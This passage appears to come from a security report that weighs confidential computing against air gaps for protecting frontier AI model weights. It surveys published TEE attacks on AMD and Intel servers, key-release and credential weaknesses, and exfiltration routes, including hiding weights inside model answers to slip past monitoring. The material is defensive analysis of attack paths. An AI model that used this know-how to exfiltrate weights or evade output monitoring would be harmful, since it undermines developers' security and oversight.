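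In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that anyone who could connect to the cache server could run code on it without logging in. Other machines cannot connect to it by default, but the project's example configuration for clusters allows them to. The flaw had been in released versions for about a year. There was no fix on the day of disclosure, but nine days later OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed only versions before 0.5.6 as vulnerable.

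None of these reports describes an attack on a confidential virtual machine or a theft of frontier weights. Leading developers may also use their own server software, whose flaws outsiders seldom hear about. But the argument applies to any server software, because a TEE runs the program it receives, and nothing in the design of TDX, SEV-SNP or Nvidia's confidential mode fixes that program's flaws.

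How much an attacker gains depends on where the flawed program runs. If the cache server has its own virtual machine without the weights, taking it over exposes only cached data and perhaps a route to other machines. If it shares a confidential virtual machine with the model, the hardware does not protect one from the other, and only ordinary operating system barriers separate them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note this disadvantage of treating a whole virtual machine as the TEE, since an attacker can then target its operating system and every service on it.

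An air-gapped server could run the same flawed version of Triton, but a remote attacker would have no connection for sending the malicious request. This is the clearest advantage of an air gap in this comparison, because the defender doesn't have to find every mistake in the serving software.

### A smaller program with fewer outputs

Defenders of confidential computing can reply that the developer could run a minimal program inside the TEE instead of a large, general-purpose server. The developer could also check the program's signature and fingerprint and restrict what it may send out.

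Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks from introduced ones. Systemic risks come from the components the system relies on, such as the processor, GPU, hypervisor and ciphers. A developer can install patches quickly and pay experts to look for unknown flaws, but usually can't redesign the chip. Introduced risks come from the developer's own design, code and settings. Most of the risk from the software that serves the model is introduced, so the developer can do a lot to reduce it.

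The design calls for a program that only loads a model and runs it. The program contains no secrets, so the developer can show its source code to everyone who has to trust it. It works with many models, so it rarely needs changing. To build it, the developer starts with an empty software image, adds only the necessary libraries and audits them. The program can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host.

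Such a program could omit some of the features in which researchers found flaws. Wiz's attack began in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. A developer serving a single model might replace that part with something simpler. A developer could also leave out LMCache, which is optional, though the service would be slower.

The program would still depend on a lot of other code, including an operating system, a GPU driver and usually libraries such as CUDA and PyTorch. RAND considers CUDA, PyTorch and similar platforms unlikely to be secure because they have too many dependencies or are too flexible. The program must also interpret whatever customers send. A developer could interpret images and documents in a separate virtual machine that never receives the weights, so that a mistake there would not immediately expose them.

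Training is harder to protect this way. Researchers constantly change their training code, so they could hardly keep to a small program that outsiders have audited line by line. The paper leaves training out of its scope, although weights stolen from a training cluster would be just as useful to a thief.

A minimal program should have fewer flaws, but nobody can say how many would remain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer a reference design but no implementation that others could test. Even careful testing can miss flaws for a long time. RAND cites earlier research that found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider finding it too.

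### How much a slow leak can carry

Restricting outputs helps because weights are so large. The time needed to copy them is their size divided by the speed of the connection:

time = size / rate

Sending a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at 1,000 bits per second would take about 254 years. Sending a 256-bit key at that rate would take about a quarter of a second.

| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
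|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.26 microseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1,000 bits per second | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |

These times are for a thief who uses the full speed of the connection without interruption. They explain why RAND recommends hardware-enforced limits on output for SL4 and above.

A busy public service, however, can't limit its total output to 1,000 bits per second. An attacker who has taken over the program in the TEE could hide weights in the model's answers. If the model chooses each token from about 130,000 possibilities, a token can carry at most 17 bits. An answer arriving at 100 tokens per second can carry up to 1,700 bits per second, and at that rate one customer account would need about 149 years to collect a terabyte.

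With 10,000 such answers at once, the attacker would need only five and a half days. A limit on each account is therefore not enough if the attacker can open thousands of accounts. Answers that carried this much hidden data would look like gibberish, though, so monitoring outside the TEE would have a good chance of noticing them. An attacker who also controlled the host could send the data out directly, unless separate network equipment limited the traffic.

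The decryption key is much easier to steal than the weights. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted file over a fast connection needs only the 32-byte key, and almost any leak is fast enough to carry that. RAND reports that many experts consider side channels too slow to carry full weights, but that attackers can use them to extract a key. Researchers have extracted keys from TEEs in the laboratory.

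With encryption, the defender has to keep only 32 bytes secret instead of a terabyte, so a strict output limit on the TEE can no longer protect the weights by itself. To make the limit effective again, the developer also has to restrict copying of the encrypted file, even though encryption is supposed to make that file safe to keep in ordinary cloud storage.

A stolen key is sometimes useless. A thief who has the data key but not the encrypted file cannot recover the model from the key's 32 bytes. A wrapped data key is useless unless the thief can get the HSM to unwrap it. The temporary keys that protect a virtual machine's memory and its link to the GPU decrypt only data encrypted under them, so they are useless after a restart unless the thief recorded that data earlier. A recording of the link made while the weights were loading would contain the whole model.

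If a thief steals the data key, the developer can re-encrypt the weights with a new one and delete the old file. The stolen key won't open the new file, but it will still open any copy of the old file that the thief has already made. Replacing only the master key doesn't stop someone who already has the data key.

### Credentials that can request keys

With encryption at rest alone, a stolen account that has permission to decrypt is all the attacker needs.

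Cloud credentials are often poorly protected. *Breaking LiteLLM* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly accessible installations of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Shriki also describes flaws that could let an attacker run code on the gateway and steal its cloud credentials. A leading AI developer is probably more careful than the average LiteLLM user, but attackers need only one neglected account with the right permissions.

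Confidential computing makes a stolen account less useful, because a request from the attacker's laptop lacks a valid attestation report. The attacker might use the account to start another copy of the approved program, but the weights would stay inside that copy's TEE.

The protection fails if the account can also change the key's access policy. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key's access policy and decrypts the file, all without having to defeat the TEE.

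Old software versions create a similar problem. If a developer replaces a TEE program that has a serious flaw but leaves the old version's fingerprint in the key service's policy, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", "enclave" being another word for a TEE. Patching the program therefore prevents this attack only if the developer also removes the old version's access to the key.

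If the developer moves the key service from the cloud account to a machine it owns, an intruder in the cloud account can no longer edit the policy, but the developer has to build a secure key service and verify attestation reports correctly. The service can generate a key inside the TEE that never leaves it. The paper interprets RAND as requiring this for SL4 and SL5. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for such a key, so the developer may have to keep a TEE running continuously and hold the key in its encrypted memory.

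A developer can also keep the key service offline and connect it only when a server needs to load the weights. This applies part of the idea of an air gap to a much smaller system. It would suit a model that runs for weeks without a restart better than a service that starts new servers every few minutes.

With a complete air gap, credentials stolen outside are useless until the attacker finds a way in. Confidential computing could offer nearly the same protection if no single online account could change the release policy. RAND recommends requiring several people to approve sensitive operations. One stolen account would then not be enough, although a patient attacker might steal several. RAND's experts also warned about "break glass" accounts, which give some employees emergency access to things like encryption keys and can bypass many normal defences.

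### Malicious updates

Attackers can also try to get the developer to approve malicious software. They might alter the source code, a library it uses, or the build server that turns the code into a program. Once the developer approves the result, it passes attestation and receives the key.

Remote attackers can get in through software developers' computers. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work over many machines. A developer running a vulnerable version could trigger the attack by visiting a malicious website. Ray's maintainers had already released a fixed version, and the US government gave federal agencies only three days to install it.

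Which attacks a key service stops depends on how it identifies approved software. If it accepts anything with the developer's signature, an attacker who steals the signing key can approve any new program. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. If the key service accepts only programs whose fingerprints are on a list, the attacker also has to get their program's fingerprint added, and the developer has a chance to inspect each new entry.

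Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds for this inspection. Two parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results, which should be identical. The comparison can expose malicious code that a build server inserted, but not malicious code that was already in the source or in a library both parties used. RAND describes a case in which attackers slipped a malicious package into the prerelease versions of PyTorch. If both parties had built a program with that package, both results would have included the malicious code and still matched.

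An air gap doesn't necessarily keep such code out, because people carry updates and model files across it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, some versions of vLLM would run code in a model's files while loading the model, before anyone sent a request. The attacker needed no connection to the server, so a model containing malicious code could have run its code on an isolated machine too.

Malicious code on an air-gapped machine still has to get the weights out. It could hide them on a disk that someone later carries to a connected computer, but this only works if disks are handled carelessly. It could also use a covert channel, such as radio signals from the machine's components, but these channels are usually very slow. A leaked key would be of little use, since the encrypted file is also behind the air gap.

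With confidential computing, the malicious program already has the decrypted weights and a working network connection. A list of permitted destinations helps only if something outside the attacker's control enforces it. In some TEE systems, a program on the host enforces the list, but the threat model assumes that the attacker controls the host. The developer would need separate network equipment to enforce the limits, which would have to restrict transfers of the encrypted file as well as traffic from the TEE.

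### Copying through the public interface

Neither encryption at rest nor confidential computing prevents distillation, because neither stops an attacker from using the model as a normal customer. An air gap prevents distillation, but only because it also prevents customers from using the model.

Model extraction is closer to weight theft than distillation is, because it uses a model's answers to calculate some of the actual weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to OpenAI's interface to recover the embedding matrix, a small part of a large model, from several of the company's models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a complete model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

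Developers can make both kinds of copying harder by limiting how many questions each customer may ask, looking for suspicious patterns and withholding details such as the probability of each possible token. However, RAND points out that someone with an employee's stolen credentials might reset the counters that enforce the question limits. Any developer that runs a public service has to accept some risk of copying, however it protects the stored weights.

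## Laboratory attacks on trusted execution by software alone

Once an intruder has taken over the host, confidential computing protects the weights only if the hardware has no exploitable flaw. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published at least eight ways for software on the host to break into virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. These attacks don't require physical access to the server, so a remote attacker with enough control of the host could run them.

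### Getting control of the host

All of these attacks require control of the hypervisor, which a remote attacker might gain with an administrator's stolen login. An attacker might also rent a virtual machine on the same server and exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported such a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. From inside a virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, researchers read 127 gigabytes of the host's memory. That memory may contain passwords and keys that help an attacker take control of the host, though reading it does not itself give control.

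Two of the attacks, Fabricked and Mior, also require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. AMD's threat model allows for this, because whoever owns a server can usually replace its firmware, though an intruder may find it harder. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde note in *FABRICKED* that some motherboards have a separate chip that lets only the manufacturer's signed firmware start. SEV-SNP does not interact with that chip, but a developer with its own data centre can choose servers that have one. An intruder would then need the manufacturer's signing key or a flaw in the chip.

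The ETH Zurich researchers used a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. This gave them the powers of a dishonest cloud provider, more than most remote attackers have. Attacks that need only the hypervisor are therefore more worrying for weight theft.

### How AMD keeps the hypervisor out

SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine, but encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting that memory or putting back an old copy. The processor therefore uses a Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each four-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware checks each attempted access against the table and blocks any that the table doesn't allow.

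A small separate processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. It runs firmware that AMD controls, and it signs the attestation reports. The PSP also keeps a page of records about each virtual machine, including a fingerprint of the software the machine started with and a setting that allows debugging. When that setting is on, the hypervisor can have the PSP decrypt any part of the virtual machine's memory.

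A key service would normally refuse to release a key to a virtual machine whose report shows debugging is on. But the report describes the debug setting at the time of the request, and the PSP takes the fingerprint only at launch. The PSP encrypts the page of records, but according to Schlüter and colleagues, only the Reverse Map Table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

An attacker who bypasses the table can therefore turn on debugging after the virtual machine has passed its check, or start a malicious program and replace its fingerprint with that of an approved one.

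### Four attacks on AMD's internal network

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon and connects them with an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. This network carries data between the processor cores, the memory, the PSP and other devices, and its settings determine where each read or write goes.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the ETH Zurich group, explains why these settings became a weak point. On an ordinary server, the BIOS and the hypervisor are trusted software, so it makes sense for them to configure the network. Confidential computing treats both as untrusted, but they can still change some of the settings. The group has published four attacks that exploit this.

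Fabricked begins with a modified BIOS that leaves some routing settings unlocked. The hypervisor changes these settings while the PSP is filling in the Reverse Map Table, so the PSP's writes never reach memory. Start-up appears to succeed, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack on a processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation, the newest at the time. Over 1,006 experiments, they needed an average of 1.59 milliseconds to turn on debugging. A single attempt has about a 50% chance of working, but the virtual machine can't detect failures, so the attacker can keep trying. The researchers also succeeded every time they tried to give a malicious virtual machine the attestation report of a harmless one.

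Schlüter and colleagues identified two causes. The PSP's firmware did not check whether the BIOS had locked the routing settings, which AMD could correct with an update. The network also applied its device rules to the PSP's requests before its memory rules. They could not tell whether this order was a hardware bug or intended, or whether fixing it would require a new processor.

Mior also interferes with the table during start-up, but it sends the PSP's writes to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card could return the expected values, so start-up finished without errors while part of the real table stayed empty.

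The team then turned on debugging and read and wrote the virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. It also forged an attestation report. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS as well as a suitable device, but AI servers contain many devices. The researchers' own summary, *Mior* (2026), classes the attack as software-only. They tested it on one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. The flaw is separate from the one behind Fabricked, so AMD's fix for Fabricked did not remove it.

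BreakFAST does not need the BIOS. The PSP carries out certain tasks at the hypervisor's request. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found in *BREAKFAST* that it uses the highest privilege on the chip even for tasks that don't require it. The hypervisor could change the addresses of internal components so that the PSP overwrote a component's settings when it was supposed to be writing to memory. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because someone without the necessary authority misuses a component that has it.

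The team used the PSP in this way to switch off the checks on devices that access memory. An ordinary GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card could then alter protected pages. In 100,000 trials on Zen 5, the researchers turned on debugging every time, in 3.2 milliseconds on average. They could also forge attestation reports. They confirmed the underlying attack on Zen 4 as well. An attacker could restore the original records afterwards, so the virtual machine's owner would have little evidence of the attack beyond a brief pause.

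Giersfeld and colleagues suggest that the PSP use lower privileges where it can and lock the components' addresses before any untrusted code runs. The first change might require new hardware. The researchers could not test either change because only AMD can modify the PSP.

Staleus also requires control of only the hypervisor. Processor cores keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, so the main memory may hold an older version. The hardware normally ensures that every component gets the latest version. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that let the hypervisor make the PSP ignore the cores' caches. The PSP and the cores then worked with different versions of the same page, so memory lost freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data.

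Schlüter and Shinde used this flaw on a Zen 5 processor to read and write the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation. The attack succeeded every time, and they found Zen 4 vulnerable as well.

They could also discard the virtual machine's most recent writes. In one experiment, they discarded random numbers that the operating system had just delivered to a program, so the program used whatever was already in that part of its memory. This could be dangerous during key release, because the virtual machine generates a temporary key pair to receive the data key. If leftover data made that key pair predictable, the host could decrypt the message containing the data key without reading the virtual machine's memory.

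AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives the flaw behind Staleus a severity score of 4.0 out of 10 and mentions a possible loss of integrity, but not of secrecy. The scoring system also gives lower scores to flaws that require high privileges, which suits an ordinary server but not confidential computing, which is meant to stop an attacker who already has those privileges. An operator who installs updates in order of severity would fix the Triton flaws, which score 9.8, long before this one.

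*RMPocalypse* (2025), by some of the same ETH Zurich researchers, had already broken SEV-SNP by attacking the Reverse Map Table during start-up. The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that supported SEV-SNP.

The four newer attacks were therefore new routes to protections that members of the same group had already shown to be fragile.

### Attacks on the processor cores

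Many processor cores run two threads at once, and the threads share some of the same circuits. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a hostile host using one thread could exploit this sharing to shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary data and the addresses it should return to. If the pointer is wrong, the program may use the wrong data or jump to the wrong instruction.

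According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker can use StackWarp to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. The attacker can also bypass password checks and run code in the kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system, which can read everything else in the machine. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 generations as affected.

An attacker needs a second thread on the same core to run StackWarp. A developer can therefore prevent the attack by turning off multithreading, though this reduces speed somewhat. According to Giersfeld and colleagues, the attestation report shows whether a virtual machine runs with multithreading, so a key service could require that it be off.

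Skyfall, an attack by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, takes data from a core's cache. To save time, the core uses a short code, calculated from an item's address, to predict where the item is in the cache. Different addresses can have the same code, so according to *SKYFALL*, an attacker can choose an address whose code matches that of protected data and sample the data, even though the processor should not allow the read.

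The attack needs control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual cleanup. The Hacker News reported that the team used this to recover a disk-encryption key and saved values from registers, the small storage locations that a core uses for the values it is working on.

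The researchers made the second result easier to obtain by changing the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. An attacker could not count on such a pause, but the researchers say a hypervisor could use an existing technique called SEV-Step to advance the virtual machine in small steps until the key appears. The experiment therefore demonstrates the leak but not a complete practical attack.

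Leaked register contents would be enough to steal an encrypted model, because a program has to load the data key into registers to decrypt the weight file. It does so mainly when loading the weights, so the attacker would have to act then or cause a restart.

AMD had already released protections against Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of leaks that became public in July 2025. Skyfall combines a new finding about the cache with gaps in those protections.

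### Attacks that read encrypted memory

AMD's memory controller always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. If the hypervisor can read the encrypted memory, it can see when a value changes and when an earlier value returns, even without the key. Researchers call this a ciphertext side channel.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) used this property in a stronger attack, *Heracles*. The hypervisor can have encrypted pages moved to new addresses, where the hardware re-encrypts them. This enabled a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker compares the encrypted form of a secret with that of known data. The researchers recovered kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords.

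Such attacks are harder if the owner of a virtual machine forbids page moves, or if an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, prevents the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory. But another flaw can undo these defences. Schlüter and Shinde describe how Staleus could get around the ban on page moves with a forged page of records, and Mior worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on.

HyperTheft, from 2024, comes closest to weight theft. Schlüter and colleagues describe it in their paper on Fabricked as using the ciphertext side channel to leak neural network weights. A related attack, CipherSteal, leaks users' inputs to those networks.

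HyperTheft would be hard to apply to a frontier model. It relies on the hypervisor watching a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but the GPU does nearly all of a large model's arithmetic in its own memory. The weights pass through the virtual machine only while they are being loaded, so the hypervisor has little to observe. An attacker would do better to look for the data key.

Researchers have also found side channels that leak keys. In *Extracting VM Secrets through Power Side Channels on AMD SEV-ES and SEV-SNP*, AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that measures the processor's power use through software. An attacker can amplify the signal by making the processor repeat parts of the victim's code, and can then recover bytes of an AES key. AMD considers it a new way to exploit known weaknesses.

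Developers can't expect AMD to fix every leak of this kind. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats another set of reported attacks as outside the SEV-SNP threat model, much as Nvidia excludes side channels from its own. Developers therefore have to protect keys in their own code, for instance by making sure its timing doesn't depend on the key.

### From the virtual machine to the weights

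None of these experiments stole the weights of a frontier model. Most ended once the researchers could read a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation report. The remaining steps to stealing weights follow from the design of Nvidia's system, in which the GPU's security depends on the CPU.

An attacker who reads the virtual machine's memory can get both the data key, which decrypts the weight file, and the 44 session keys. The program can erase the data key once it has loaded the weights, but it can't erase the session keys, because it needs them to communicate with the GPU.

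The session keys are most useful to an attacker who recorded the traffic to the GPU while the weights were loading. An attacker who missed the loading could restart the virtual machine, since the host controls when it runs, and record the next load. A restart creates new session keys, so the attacker would have to break into the new virtual machine as well.

Several of the attacks also let the hypervisor write to the virtual machine's memory. An attacker could then change the approved program so that it copies the weights back from the GPU, and decrypt the copy with the stolen session keys.

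Forging an attestation report is a shorter attack, because the attacker doesn't need to find a virtual machine already running the model. The attacker starts a malicious program in a new confidential virtual machine and gives the approved program's fingerprint in the forged report. The key service then sends the data key to the malicious program. Checking the GPU's report as well would not help, since the GPU and its firmware are genuine.

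The attacker still has to ask the key service for the key. A service that releases keys only during planned restarts could refuse an unexpected request or alert someone. An attacker could still wait for a planned restart, but would have fewer opportunities. The restriction offers no protection against the attacks that read a virtual machine's memory after it has received the key.

### How long the repairs took

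AMD usually sends fixes to server manufacturers before the researchers publish. The dates below are AMD's own release dates, and operators may have installed the updates later.

| Attack | Control needed | Generations shown vulnerable | AMD's fixes | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | July and October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 | November and December 2025 | April 2026 |
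| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Advisory in May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | December 2025 | 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Zen 5 | August 2026, with more planned for December | November 2026 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC servers | August 2026, with more planned for November | November 2026 |

The ETH Zurich researchers reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the company released fixes for its main Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors about four months later, between 26 November and 15 December. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026, so operators had roughly another four months to install the update beforehand.

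Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's project page, *BreakFAST* (2026), dates the private report to 26 September 2025 and publication to 12 May 2026, seven and a half months later.

After AMD releases a firmware fix, the server manufacturer has to turn it into a BIOS update for each model, and the operator has to install the update and restart the machines. Mior was published in November 2026, but AMD did not plan to send the platform firmware to manufacturers until December.

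A developer can at least refuse to use machines that lack a fix. For Fabricked, AMD lists the minimum firmware version an attestation report should show, and a key service can reject anything older. The forged reports in these experiments carried a false fingerprint of the virtual machine, but the researchers did not show that they could also falsify the firmware version. This check should therefore work against known flaws, provided the developer promptly raises the required version and is willing to take unpatched servers out of service.

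Such a check doesn't help during the months when some people know about a flaw but no fix exists. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, even though confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from those same providers. Early notice also gives remote attackers another target, because they could break into a company that has the details and use them before the fix is ready.

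### Intel's shorter record

A developer could avoid all of these AMD flaws by choosing servers with Intel's TDX. Researchers have published fewer software attacks on TDX, but some exist. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reported on Heckler, which the ETH Zurich group disclosed in 2024. In that attack, a malicious hypervisor changes what a program in the virtual machine does by sending interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. The researchers presented the wider family of attacks as a threat to both TDX and SEV-SNP.

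The 2026 paper *TDXRay* examines side channels in TDX using real-world programs. In its response, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), AMD lists four series of its server processors as affected but says that the paper introduces no new vulnerabilities in its products. AMD advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data.

That advice matters more for keys than for weights. A program that multiplies by a large table of weights generally reads the same locations in the same order, whatever the weights are. Watching its memory accesses could reveal the model's size and layout but would reveal little about the weights. Badly written encryption code, however, might access different locations depending on the key.

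The two companies' records differ partly because researchers can study more of AMD's technology than Intel's. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel when they began work on Fabricked, but gave up because Intel's method of checking the BIOS settings is proprietary and undocumented. They relied on source code that AMD had published for the PSP's firmware and for starting its processors, and this openness in effect made AMD's flaws easier to find and fix.

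Intel's design could also be safer because it checks the BIOS settings with signed code on the main processor cores, whereas AMD relies on a separate processor that communicates over the vulnerable network. Schlüter and colleagues cite a review by Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, which found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious BIOS. But the reviewers complained that they lacked specifications and source code.

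Intel's record is therefore weak evidence that TDX would resist an attack by a state. Secrecy about the design hinders academics more than it hinders an intelligence service, which could try to steal Intel's internal documents over a network.

### Flaws still to be found

AMD has fixed or is fixing the flaws described in these papers, so a fully updated server should resist the published attacks. It is harder to tell how many similar flaws remain. While working on Staleus, Schlüter and Shinde tried to survey the settings on AMD's internal control network. On Zen 5 alone, the hypervisor could read about 8.6 million settings that were not blank.

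Testing all the settings is impractical, because reading or changing the wrong one can crash the whole machine. Schlüter and Shinde estimated that scanning just one of the network's 4,096 sections could take two and a half years if every access caused a crash and a five-minute restart. They still found other settings that let the hypervisor redirect the PSP's memory requests. In their tests this only made the PSP stop responding, but they believe that someone who knows the hardware better might be able to exploit it.

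Very small teams found most of these flaws. Staleus has two authors, and Fabricked and BreakFAST have three each. The attackers that the SL5 standard is meant to stop would have far more people and money. They could buy every server model, examine it in private and keep any flaw secret. A team of that size would probably find flaws that the academics missed.

SEV-SNP is still useful, because an intruder who takes over an updated host also needs a new hardware flaw or a mistake in the developer's software. Many criminal groups would probably fail to find either. A well-funded state might already have a suitable hardware flaw in reserve, and the developer would have no way of knowing. An air gap would keep a remote attacker from reaching the hypervisor to use such a flaw, as it would with flaws in the serving software.

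## Physical attacks and forged attestation

Anyone with enough money can buy a server that supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, so a remote attacker can physically attack their own machine without access to the developer's servers. This can help them obtain the weights over a network, because a key service verifies a distant machine only by its attestation report. If the attacker extracts the key that signs these reports, or gets the processor to sign a false one, the key service may send them the key that decrypts the weights.

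In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that could serve this purpose. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit placed between a processor and its memory.

### Four interposers

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. It is a passive interposer, which reads memory traffic without altering it. The team used it to extract the key that signs attestation reports for Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

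Battering RAM is an active interposer, which changes the memory traffic. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so software allowed to use one address can tamper with the data behind the other. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, said the interposer cost under 50 euros and worked despite the fixes Intel and AMD had made after the team's earlier attack, BadRAM. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attack gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

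Both attacks used servers with DDR4 memory. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap, but in October 2025 *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that it can be tapped too. They note that earlier research had put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000. They did it for under $1,000, using tools a hobbyist could own. On Intel servers, they extracted attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they took signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine even though AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, because that feature restricts only the hypervisor, not a probe on the wires.

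DDRop followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 in parts for each device, not counting research and assembly. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop is compact, works at full speed and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, the attacker does everything in software.

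| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Weakness | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Deterministic encryption | Attestation key extracted from SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | DDR4 | Deterministic encryption and duplicate addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Deterministic encryption | Attestation keys extracted for SGX and TDX |
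| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Missing freshness | False launch measurement in a valid TDX report |

TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's operating system or hypervisor. Attackers already have this on their own servers, but it is hard to get on someone else's.

### Deterministic encryption

Server processors encrypt memory with the AES cipher in a mode called XTS or a close relative, XEX. In simplified form:

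ciphertext = AES(data ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask

The symbol ⊕ stands for combining two strings of bits, and the processor calculates the mask from the memory address. The mask makes identical data at two different addresses look different once encrypted. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same data written to the same address again encrypts to the same result.

An attacker with an interposer can exploit the same ciphertext side channel that a malicious hypervisor uses on AMD servers. If a piece of data has only a few possible values, the attacker can build a dictionary that matches each value with its ciphertext.

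TEE.fail used this against the code that signs attestation reports. To calculate a signature, the code prepares a table of numbers and then reads entries in an order that depends on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted entries as the processor wrote them and recognised them when it read them back. They worked out the key from the order of the reads during a single signature.

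Careful programming did not prevent this. The signing code in the AMD experiment came from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and takes the same time to run whatever the key is. Developers write such code to defeat timing attacks, but it still moves recognisable data in and out of memory.

Intel previously used a better design in SGX on its desktop processors, where the encryption included a value that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. But that version could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Intel discontinued the desktop version partly because of its performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will keep the weakness until their owners replace them.

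### Missing freshness

Memory encryption on these servers also lacks freshness, meaning it does not check that the data read is the latest version written. The Staleus attack exploited this gap with a processor setting. DDRop exploits it by making the memory silently discard chosen writes, so the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

To detect the outdated data, the processor would have to track the current version of every memory block somewhere the attacker couldn't alter. For a terabyte of memory, that takes a lot of extra storage and many extra memory accesses.

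De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to break TDX by attacking the tables that record which physical memory a virtual machine may use. Intel's TDX module, the trusted software that manages these tables, clears each new table before use. DDRop discarded the writes that clear the table, which left entries of the attacker's choice in it. The attacker's virtual machine could then access any part of the server's memory.

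In one of two demonstrations, the researchers turned on the debug setting of somebody else's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and had the host read out the virtual machine's memory. They could then restore the original setting, so the victim's attestation status never changed.

In the other, they started a virtual machine with their own software and overwrote its launch measurement, the fingerprint of that software, with the fingerprint of a legitimate program. The TDX module then signed a valid report containing the substituted fingerprint. Fabricked and Mior had already forged reports on AMD servers using software alone. DDRop needs an interposer, but it shows that reports can be forged on Intel servers too.

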